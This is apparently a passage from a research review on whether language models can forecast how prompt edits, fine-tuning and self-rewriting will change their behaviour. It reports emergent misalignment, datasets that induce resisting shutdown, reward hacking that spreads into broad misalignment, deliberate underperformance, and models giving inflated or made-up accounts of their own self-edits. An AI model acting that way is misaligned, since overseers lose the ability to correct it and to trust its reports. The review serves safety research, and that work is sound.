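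Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its answer would become a given target, and then answered the new version in a fresh conversation. Five of the seven gave the target answer at least 92% of the time when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, but none did so more than 13% of the time on arithmetic problems.

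In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly gave 16 as the weight of a box of sweets, then had to rewrite the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26. A failure like this shows weak arithmetic at least as much as weak self-knowledge, especially because the researchers asked for the final answer without working.

The models did much better on arithmetic when they could still see the earlier conversation. Gemma 2 27B's success rate rose from 6% to 85%. A model that can see the target may repeat it, so a fair test needs a fresh conversation.

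A drastic edit will change almost any answer, so Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured the size of each edit as well as whether it worked. In one of their three tasks, a model had to say whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They asked the model about all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew exactly where its answer switched and the smallest edit that would change it for each house.

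The size of an edit was the average change across all features, with each change expressed as a share of that feature's range. For example, the number of bedrooms runs from one to five, so adding one bedroom is a change of a quarter of the range. Averaged over four features, this edit has a size of 0.25/4, or about 0.06.

When researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for any edit that would change its answer, it always succeeded. On house prices, however, its edits were larger than necessary by 0.42 on average, where 1 is the distance between the two most extreme houses. When it had to make a cheap house expensive, it proposed the biggest house possible nearly half the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of everything else. Anyone could have predicted that the model would call that house expensive.

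When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually made edits that were too small. In a task about people's incomes, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient edit 15% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler explanations for the failures. They found little sign that the models' answers were too unstable for any edit to work reliably, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Nor did o3 have trouble comparing the sizes of edits, which it did perfectly in a separate test. The researchers also read 30 samples of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights. The reasoning never explicitly addressed whether an edit would change the model's own answer, and it often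 read like guesses about some other model. Telling the model to predict its own answers as it went along raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Given these results, the high scores for writing edits in the table above may not reflect self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues asked for small edits but counted any edit that changed the answer as a success. In a question about the first annual exhibition of a society of illustrators, one of their models replaced "first" with "second". A model doesn't need to know anything about itself to see that this edit will probably change the answer.

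The studies disagree about whether larger models are better at this. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between success and general ability, and no benefit from reasoning. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) concludes that success depends mainly on size, because larger models' edits changed their own decisions more often. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found mixed results. The larger of their two Llama models beat the smaller on all six sets of questions, while the larger Gemma and Mistral models did better on some and worse on others.

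The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of success. Larger models may be better at writing edits that change their answers without being able to predict more precisely where those answers switch. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also found that one way of prompting made models' edits smaller and more like those people would choose, but less likely to change the answer.

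### Training models to predict the effect

Zeng and colleagues tried to teach the three open models in the table to predict themselves better, which required many edits with known effects. Claude Opus 4.5 edited questions from about 100 public datasets, aiming for edits that looked harmless but would change the answer, or looked important but wouldn't. The model in training answered both versions of each question, and the researchers labelled each edit by whether the answer changed. Claude often misjudged what an edit would do, so the researchers sent failed edits back to it for revision. This suggests that outside forecasters would find the task hard too.

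They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model gave 16 answers to each question about itself. An answer in the required format earned 0.5 points, plus up to 1 point for accuracy. Training made answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely.

The labels described the model as it was before training, so they could have become wrong as its behaviour changed. This is the fixed-point problem that Blandfort and Pawar ran into. It seems to have mattered little here, because updating the labels during training didn't improve results in tests on Llama.

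| Model | Average skill before training | Average skill after training | "Will this edit change your answer?" before | "Will this edit change your answer?" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.03 |

Training on all the question types together raised every model's average. But on the yes-or-no question, which is closest to judging a proposed modification, Llama only matched the baseline and the other two models did slightly worse than before.

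Some of the improvement came from the models giving readable answers more often, rather than from better self-prediction. An answer that the scoring program can't read counts as completely wrong, and early in training the models sometimes ran out of space while reasoning and never answered. The researchers estimate that better predictions account for 38% of GPT-OSS's improvement in raw score and 45% of Llama's, and readable answers for the rest. Qwen's share from better predictions was 88%, but its improvement was the smallest.

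Training on one type of question sometimes helped with others. After Llama practised only identifying which part of a prompt mattered most, its score for choosing which of three edits would change its answer rose from −0.06 to +0.15, compared with +0.07 after practising that choice directly. This transfer depended on reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Llama to imitate example answers to a single type of question, its average score fell to −0.07 because it often answered the other types with gibberish.

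A harder version of the training covers whole conversations. One language model plays the user for up to ten turns, and another rates how strongly the tested model shows a behaviour such as flattery or self-preservation, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then return to an earlier point, change one thing and rerun the conversation from there. In one example, a business adviser was helping to plan staff meals, and the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make it prioritise animal welfare. The tested model has to predict the new rating without seeing either conversation in full.

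This resembles a real decision about changing an AI system's instructions more than a hint in an arithmetic problem does, because a small change can affect every later turn. Training on these predictions alone raised Llama's and GPT-OSS's average scores on the nine original question types but lowered Qwen's.

### Predicting another model's answers

Zeng and colleagues tested models trained to estimate how likely an edit is to change an answer. If training had taught the models to use inside information about themselves, each should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. This counts against inside information, but Llama was much weaker than Qwen before training, so Qwen may just have been better at the task in general.

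Qwen and GPT-OSS were more evenly matched, and each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Qwen scored +0.129 on its own behaviour, while GPT-OSS scored +0.067 on Qwen's. GPT-OSS scored +0.125 on its own behaviour, while Qwen scored +0.085 on GPT-OSS's. The researchers conclude that the gains from training don't consistently come from privileged access, which leaves open the possibility that some do.

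Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, that training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even if the other model was far more capable. They fine-tuned models to describe what features inside a network represent, how its activations affect one another, and how particular words in a prompt influence the output. The correct answers came from existing tools for examining networks.

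The two studies asked different questions, which may explain some of the conflict between their results. Anyone who reads a prompt and an edit can often guess the effect, but an outsider has far less to go on when asked what a feature deep inside a network represents. However, the influence of particular words on the output is close to what Zeng and colleagues asked about, so the two studies still partly conflict.

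Zeng and colleagues also used their benchmark to test two of the models that Li and colleagues had released, and both scored about −0.38. This suggests that a model can learn to explain itself in one setting and fail badly in another. It doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the two models had learned from examples based on a single set of exam questions, by the same kind of imitation that worsened Llama's answers to unfamiliar questions.

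Even weak self-predictions might be useful as hints. Zeng and colleagues had models describe, for each of 100 scenarios, what they were unsure about, what they might miss and what kind of pressure would make them misbehave. An auditing model read these descriptions before trying to provoke misbehaviour. With the descriptions, it was slightly more successful against Llama and Qwen, but most of the differences were within the margin of error.

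## Can a model forecast what fine-tuning will do to it?

A model can read its fine-tuning examples before approving the run, but they often reveal little about what the training will do. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on code that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the models learned to write insecure code but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for coding. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so knowing that the code was flawed was not enough to predict the result.

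Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to about 41% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%.

Fine-tuning a model on good examples can still have bad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made two training sets from chemistry questions that people had asked online. One paired each question with its most upvoted answer, and the other with its most downvoted. Both sets made models broadly misaligned, but the downvoted answers had a stronger effect.

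### Side effects that surprise experts

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several side effects of fine-tuning besides misbehaviour. After training on outdated names for birds, a model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, an example of what its discoverers call weird generalization. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it. For instance, a model trained on number sequences can pick up the favourite animal of the model that wrote them. Such surprises also occur outside the laboratory. Anthropic found that a set of business-skill examples used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the deployed model more dishonest.

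Researchers had found only a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues automated the search. Language models wrote or altered small datasets, typically of about 150 examples, and the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each one. They found 6,575 datasets that each produced one of eight chosen behaviours but resembled ordinary training data and gave other models little hint of the effect. One consists of everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

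The researchers then asked 21 machine-learning experts to read some of the datasets and pick which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused more than one, so a random guess was right half the time. The experts were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. When the model missed the behaviour a dataset was built to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets also caused, so its score is less impressive than it looks. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model was right 57% of the time, the experts 21% and a random guess 12.5%. The search had favoured hard cases, so forecasts for ordinary training data might be more accurate.

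Training can also have narrower effects than its designers want. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model forecasting the effects of its own fine-tuning therefore has to predict both that a few hundred bad answers about money will change how it talks about everything and that careful training in honesty may not carry over to the next task.

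### Why a trial in the prompt can mislead

A model could try to preview the effects of fine-tuning by putting the training examples in its prompt and seeing how it then answers other questions. This often gives much the same result as fine-tuning when the questions resemble the examples, but it is a poor guide when they don't. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program report that emergent misalignment and some forms of subliminal learning appear after fine-tuning but not when the same examples are only in the model's prompt.

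*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), however, cites work by Afonin and colleagues showing that narrow examples in a prompt can make models broadly misaligned. If a model behaves badly when given the training examples in a prompt, that is therefore a useful warning, but good behaviour is weak evidence that training on them would be safe.

### A test of forecasts

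Chen and colleagues built the largest test of whether anyone can forecast these effects before training. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one fault in one field, such as invented medical statistics or overconfident financial predictions. Six contain accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public collections of training data, some with faulty examples mixed in.

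The misbehaviour rate is how often a model picks the one bad option out of four in a set of multiple-choice questions. In one question, a student asks how to improve a paper and will judge the assistant by the number of references. The bad option is to add references whether or not they are relevant.

Besides being statistically significant, a rise has to exceed what harmless training produces. The researchers used the six factual datasets to set that limit for each model:

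threshold = μ + Kσ

where μ is the average change after factual training and σ is its standard deviation. The researchers chose K separately for each model so that factual training would cross the threshold no more than 5% of the time. If factual training raised a model's rate of flattery by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K were 2, then only a rise of more than 1.1 points would count.

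The main test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which appeared in the cases used to build the forecasting systems. Each case combines a model, a dataset and a kind of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour rose in 95 of the 426 cases.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model due to be trained | 0.448 |
| Leading models, given a prompt | 0.48 to 0.653 |
| An open model trained on outcomes of earlier fine-tuning | 0.682 |
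| Leading models told how weaker models turned out after the same training | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| A formula that combines the four signals | 0.801 |

The models that forecast how fine-tuning would change them did slightly worse than guessing, but the difference may be due to chance. Random guessing would score at least this far from 0.5 about one time in eight even if all 426 cases were independent, which they aren't, because many share a dataset.

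Chen and colleagues also caution against reading this as a failure of introspection. The models forecasting themselves were weaker than the leading models used as outside forecasters, so they may simply be worse at forecasting. A fairer test would ask two equally capable models to forecast both their own future behaviour and each other's. Without that comparison, the result shows that these models can't do the task, but not whether they have inside information that would help.

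The leading models did little better, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest at 0.653. On a version of the test with equal numbers of rises and non-rises, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Showing forecasters more than 100 training examples didn't help.

General knowledge about training can make forecasts worse. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, models predicted how far a model's loss, a measure of its errors on the training text, would fall during fine-tuning. One group of runs went through the data several times. When told this, Claude Opus 5 typically predicted 2.7 times the actual fall, and 43 of its 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. Repeated data does cause both, but Claude greatly overestimated their effect. The same information slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts.

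### The four signals

The best forecaster in the test splits the problem into parts. A language model with search tools samples the dataset and writes a short report on whatever bad patterns it finds. A second model reads the report and scores how consistently the data push towards each kind of misbehaviour. The system then combines four numbers:

- α, how often this kind of misbehaviour rose in earlier fine-tuning runs
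- γ, how consistently the dataset pushes towards this kind of misbehaviour
- B, the dataset's highest γ score for any kind of misbehaviour
- b, how often the model already picks the bad option before training.

B is there because of emergent misalignment. A dataset that pushes hard towards one fault tends to cause others too, so a strong push towards flattery is also a warning about deception. The formula is

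z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability of a rise = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

with each signal measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, it is 48%. If α is too, it is 71%.

γ has a minus sign because it and B nearly always rise and fall together, so the formula can give one of them too much weight and correct for it with the other. The sign is not evidence that a stronger push towards deception makes deception less likely. The forecasts were just as good without γ.

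Reading the data clearly helps, since the AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.74 without γ and B. Much of the remaining predictive power came from α, which reflects that some kinds of misbehaviour are easier to cause than others. But α is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between two datasets if the only worry is deception.

The formula's probabilities were also more accurate than forecasting the average rate of 22% every time. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for the constant forecast (lower is better). GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when given the same four signals, but its Brier score was 0.206, which is worse than the constant forecast.

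Only b in the formula depends on the model whose behaviour it forecasts, and b's effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for cases that shared a dataset. Chen and colleagues accept that their system mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. Any outsider who can read the data could make the same estimate.

Self-knowledge could still be useful. In the cases used to build the formula, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular models reacting differently to particular datasets, though some of that was noise. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained five other models on their datasets. Effects that other models had foreseen appeared in all five 84% of the time, compared with 53% for effects that none had foreseen. The effects that are hardest to foresee from the data therefore seem to depend more on the model. A model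 with inside information about its future might predict these effects better, but no one has shown that any model has such information.

### What multiple-choice questions miss

Chen and colleagues describe their questions as a stand-in for open-ended behaviour. A model that recognises the bad option on a list may still flatter a user over a long conversation, and a model that sometimes picks that option may never do anything similar in practice. Outside the factual datasets, 15% of the measured rises were also smaller than one percentage point.

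To examine the gap between questions and conversations, the researchers used the forecasts to filter training data. They took 1,000 public conversations, removed the 244 that seemed most likely to cause misbehaviour, and fine-tuned models on the rest. On the multiple-choice measure, all four models tested misbehaved less than they did after training on the full set. For GPT-4.1, however, removing 244 conversations at random reduced misbehaviour even more.

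Another model then held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning their behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before any fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the conversations and 2.91 after training on the cleaned set. The difference between the two trained versions was too small to distinguish from zero. The AUROC of 0.801 therefore measures how well the system forecasts answers to multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy at forecasting behaviour in conversation is unknown.

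### Accepting ten changes in a row

The four-signal system was right 69.7% of the time on the version of the test with equal numbers of rises and non-rises. Suppose an AI system used a filter like this to accept or reject changes to itself. Suppose also that 22% of the proposed changes were harmful, and that the filter was right 69.7% of the time for both harmful and harmless changes.

Out of 1,000 proposed changes, 220 are harmful, and the filter wrongly accepts about 67 of them. It also accepts about 544 of the 780 harmless ones. The harmful share of the accepted changes is

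(0.22 × 0.303) / (0.22 × 0.303 + 0.78 × 0.697) ≈ 0.109

or about 11%. The filter has halved the risk, at the cost of rejecting 236 harmless changes. But if the system accepts ten changes, the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.109)^10 ≈ 0.68

With no filter, it would be 92%. The filter would have to be correct about 98% of the time to bring it down to 5%.

The result depends on several assumptions. The 22% comes from a test in which researchers deliberately included harmful datasets. If only 2% of proposed changes were harmful, the chance of accepting at least one harmful change in ten would be about 8%. But the 22% covers one kind of misbehaviour at a time. A training run can go wrong in any of 16 ways, so the share of runs that cause some harm is at least 22% and probably higher. The 69.7% is an average over harmful and harmless cases, and the filter may be better at one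 than the other. "Harmful" also covers any measurable rise in misbehaviour, however small.

The calculation treats the ten decisions as independent, but a filter's errors tend to repeat. Even using the forecasting signals, a classifier that Chen and colleagues tested caught only about a fifth of the training examples in which an assistant deliberately underperformed. A filter that misses most examples of one fault might accept a whole series of changes with that fault. In the extreme case where the filter is right about all ten changes or wrong about all ten, the chance of any harm stays at 11%, but if any change is harmful, all ten are.

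Finally, a system's forecasts may get worse over a series of changes. If an accepted change damages its ability to forecast, later changes become riskier, much as small losses can compound in the theorem of Tětek and colleagues.

### Training a model to predict its own generalisation

Since prompting works poorly, developers might train a model to forecast. The researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried this with a method that turns the trial in the prompt into something a model can practise. It has three steps:

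1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on one subject, such as slightly harmful career advice.
2. Ask the copy questions about another subject, such as how much to invest, and record its answers.
3. Show the original model some of the career examples in its prompt, ask it the same investment questions, and train it to give the answers that the copy gave.

The copy trained on the career examples might say "Go all-in on the stock market", while the original, which has only read them, would decline to give unethical advice. The training pushes the original towards the copy's answer. After training on enough pairs of subjects, the model should be able to read examples from a new subject and answer as it would if it had trained on them.

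The researchers trained the model to forecast on 50 subjects and tested it on another 50. A judge model rated the predicted and real answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the gap between the ratings. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the forecasts did better than every baseline, including the untrained model's answers and estimates taken from other pairs of subjects, but worse than the fine-tuned copies' real answers.

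For a model with 0.5 billion weights, the method was less accurate than those borrowed estimates, mostly because its ratings were too high or too low overall. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because training had hardly any effect to forecast. The small model's harmfulness depended almost entirely on the question, whatever subject it had trained on.

The larger model's success may not show much foresight either. Someone who notices that bad career advice leads to bad financial advice can easily guess the rest of the test, and the researchers accept that a person might do as well. They therefore tested a 14-billion-parameter model on unrelated preferences, such as how to apologise or how many books to read. Its forecasts were also good, but the effects were still fairly predictable. For example, a model trained to want a career as an artist became more likely to say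 it copes with stress through creative activities.

The researchers tried to reproduce surprising effects, including nine cases of weird generalization, so that they could test the method on them. None of the effects appeared in models with up to 14 billion weights, possibly because the original experiments used much larger models. So it is still unknown whether the method can forecast a surprising effect. Ye and colleagues have since published datasets that would allow such a test, because they were designed to work on a model with only 1.7 billion weights.

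Training a model to predict how fine-tuning would change it also changes its weights, so even a successful forecaster predicts what the original model would become, and the original differs slightly from the forecaster. Blandfort and Pawar ran into the same problem when they trained models to describe their own current behaviour. A company could avoid it by using the trained forecaster only for predictions and fine-tuning only the original model.

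### Forecasts from a model's activations

Some researchers look at the model's activations before training instead of its answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and spreads most to prompts that the model already represents similarly to the training examples.

For each dataset, they averaged the untrained model's activations over all the training prompts. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average:

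distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns of activation point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After fine-tuning, a judge model rated how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, so prompts at smaller distances tended to get more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

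This is strong evidence that the damage follows a pattern, but the figure overstates how well the method would work as a forecast. The researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise in single answers. They also reported the result from the best layer of each network, although many other layers showed the effect too. More importantly, they already knew that all four datasets cause emergent misalignment. Distance helps predict which questions a misaligned model will answer badly, not whether a new dataset will misalign a model.

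Zhang and colleagues got a weaker result when they predicted alignment scores for individual questions. Activations from before the fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the differences in score between questions.

Li and colleagues also found that the format of the training data matters. They rewrote medical advice as short computer programs with the same content, and did the reverse for insecure code. Models trained on the code versions gave about half as many misaligned answers on average. An auditor who judged only the content would have expected no difference. In another experiment, they instructed a model to be evil instead of training it. Its answers showed no link between distance and evilness, which fits the finding that prompting a model can be a poor way to predict the effects of training.

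Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate the training instead. They ran the untrained model on the training examples and averaged its activations, *h*. Then they added a multiple of that average to the model's activations, *a*, while it answered test questions:

new activations = *a* + *k* × *h*

If the data contain a hidden bias towards something, adding *h* should bias the model the same way without changing its weights. The researchers tested this with data biased towards pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the examples. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 14 billion weights named each as its favourite.

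| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast got the direction right but missed nearly all of the change, and the New York forecast got the direction wrong. The researchers tried values of *k* from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't yet run the training may not know which value to choose.

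They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. Those forecasts were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change.

The method takes about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of the fine-tuning it replaces on this model. It needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems, but a developer could, and so could an AI system able to inspect its own network. The partial successes suggest that a model's present activations carry some information about what training would do to it, though the model may not be able to report this information when asked.

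### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fine-tuning on a fixed set of example answers. Companies also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can have similar side effects. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite, models that learned to cheat their scoring system during reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly.

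None of the forecasting studies described here, including Chen and colleagues', tested forecasts of reinforcement learning. Its effects are probably harder to forecast, because there is no finished dataset to read. The model produces its own training material during training, and what it learns depends on which answers it happens to try and which of them score well. A forecaster who read only the tasks and the scoring rules would have to work out whether the model would find a loophole, and then how that would change the rest of its behaviour.

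Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting from an early stage of the run, when there would be some behaviour to examine but still time to stop. A system that has to approve its own training would then need to let the training begin before deciding whether to allow it.

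## What happens when models judge their own changes

An AI system that can't predict how a change will affect it may still be able to test the change and judge the results. Stroganov gave six models tools to test changes to their own system prompts and let them decide which changes to keep and when to stop.

### Six models rewriting their own instructions

Each model started with an empty system prompt. In every round it read its current prompt, wrote one or more drafts, and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used a draft as its system prompt. It could then adopt the draft, abandon it, or say that no further change was worth making. When it adopted a draft, it left a message explaining the change to its successor, which began the next round with the new prompt.

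The models worked under three instructions. Under the first, they could do whatever they liked, including nothing. Under the second, they had to make themselves happier, and under the third, they had to make themselves better, with "better" left undefined. Each model did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. A run normally ended after 20 new versions if the model hadn't stopped by then.

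| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Both Claude models stopped making changes in every run, after an average of about three versions. GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let one of the other GPT-4o runs continue to version 101, and the model was still making changes. The instruction mattered less than the model, but it did have an effect. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs when told they could do as they liked, and in 7 of 18 when told to improve.

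The models that rejected the most drafts and tested the most generally stopped soonest, with exceptions such as Gemini, which rejected nearly half of its drafts and still rarely stopped. The percentages are rough because each model had only nine runs, and a technical limit cut off all three of Grok's improvement runs. Stopping early doesn't prove good judgement, since a model might stop out of habit.

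### The old prompt judges the new one

Stroganov then checked whether the changes adopted in the improvement runs were improvements. This was almost a direct use of the current-value test, because the model judged each new prompt while running under the old one.

For each sampled change, Stroganov took a question the model had written to test the draft and generated two fresh answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. The model, running under the old prompt, picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. Gemini was no longer available, so the audit covers five models.

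| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The models that kept rewriting themselves showed little improvement when they judged their own answers. GPT-4o compared its old and new answers from its first change through version 96 and never consistently preferred the new ones. GPT-5.1 preferred its old answers more than twice as often as its new ones. In one set of rewrites, its prompt grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and it repeatedly judged the answers under the older prompt to be more focused and concrete.

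These counts are small. If GPT-5.1's old and new answers had been equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. For Opus's seven-to-one split, the figure is 7%. Grok's results are close to those expected from a judge choosing at random, which would pick the new answer twice in a quarter of comparisons, pick the old answer twice in another quarter, and contradict itself in the rest.

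GPT-4o agreed with itself in none of the 20 comparisons, though choosing at random would have produced agreement in about ten. It must have chosen by the position of the answers every time. Its changes may have made no difference, or it may have been unable to detect the difference they made. Stroganov acknowledges that the audit can't distinguish between these explanations, because each model judged its own changes and nobody scored the answers against an outside standard.

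Most of Claude's successes came from its first change, which was to write a system prompt where it had none. The two Claude models made only three later changes in total in these runs. Of the six comparisons testing those changes, two showed an improvement, two showed a decline and two were undecided. But across all five models, the first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5.

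The audit was also easier than a real decision, because the judge could read the answers given under the new prompt instead of predicting them. The old and new prompts also ran on the same weights, which probably determine most of a model's standards. When Stroganov had the model judge again with no system prompt, its verdict matched the one it gave under the old prompt in 51 of the 60 comparisons where the old prompt wasn't empty.

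### What the models claimed

The models confidently justified changes that did very little. GPT-4o described version 50 of its longest run as a "significant improvement" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. The model had kept the same eight sections and changed some adjectives, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". Grok added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward".

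Part of the problem is how the models tested their changes. In 531 test conversations during its improvement runs, GPT-4o never tried the same question on two versions of its prompt, so it had nothing to compare the new answers with. Claude Opus did this 13 times in far fewer conversations. Other kinds of careful testing didn't lead models to stop, however. Grok reused old test questions 37 times, more than any other model, to check that earlier gains had survived, but it never chose to stop in its improvement runs.

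The choice of test questions also mattered. Nearly four fifths of GPT-4o's tests were routine requests for help and almost none involved a crisis, yet it wrote "Advanced Crisis De-escalation Frameworks" into its final prompt. Its follow-up questions moved on to a new topic instead of challenging the previous answer. Claude Opus questioned answers more closely. In one conversation, it asked a copy running under a draft prompt what it would change. The copy complained that the prompt mentioned "sycophancy" several times. When Opus pointed out that the word didn't appear in the prompt, the copy admitted making the criticism up. A model can evidently be wrong even about the prompt it is running under.

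An apparent improvement in one conversation under a new prompt may be random variation, but Stroganov found no mention of that possibility in 631 notes in which models evaluated their changes or explained their decisions. The Claude models stopped making changes on the same weak evidence on which the others continued. Stopping kept them from accumulating useless changes, but they had no better way of telling useful changes from useless ones.

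### Values that stay the same on paper

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version, and GPT-4o kept them through 100 rewrites. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. This is mildly reassuring, but it describes only the wording of the prompts, and Stroganov didn't measure whether a model became more or less honest as its prompt changed.

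Another reason stable wording is weak evidence of stable behaviour is that the models were probably writing down what they had already learned in training. Their weights never changed, and when Stroganov asked them about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's answers resembled its own later prompts more than those of any other model. If so, sentences about honesty would remain after a hundred rewrites whether or not the rewrites affected how honestly the model behaved.

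Wording can also change while behaviour stays the same. In 22 of the 54 runs, words about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared from the prompt at some point. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty, but a model trained to be helpful and to admit doubt might well still do both.

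The instruction to become happier had a larger effect on what the models wrote. On average, 31% of the prompts from the happiness runs mentioned the user, compared with 99% of those from the improvement runs. A developer who read only the list of values would have missed this shift away from serving the user.

### Agents that edit their own values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, measured the effect of changing an agent's stated values. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5 a program to improve over 15 sessions, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. Its instructions included a value statement of about 135 words. The "openness" version told the agent to prefer bold changes to small safe ones, while the opposite version, "conservation", told it to favour proven approaches. Other agents got different values,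 no values, or an unrelated text of similar length as a placebo.

Across six coding tasks, agents with the openness values scored higher than agents with none, and agents with the conservation values scored lower. On one contest problem, about finding a polygon that satisfies certain constraints, every openness agent settled on one broad type of search method and every conservation agent settled on another. Later sessions inherited the code containing these choices, so restoring an agent's original values late in a run might not restore the behaviour those values would have led to.

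In these runs, the researchers restored the value statement before every session. They then repeated the polygon task but let the agents rewrite their values as they went, with the safety rules still fixed.

| Starting values | Score with fixed values | Score when the agent could edit them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

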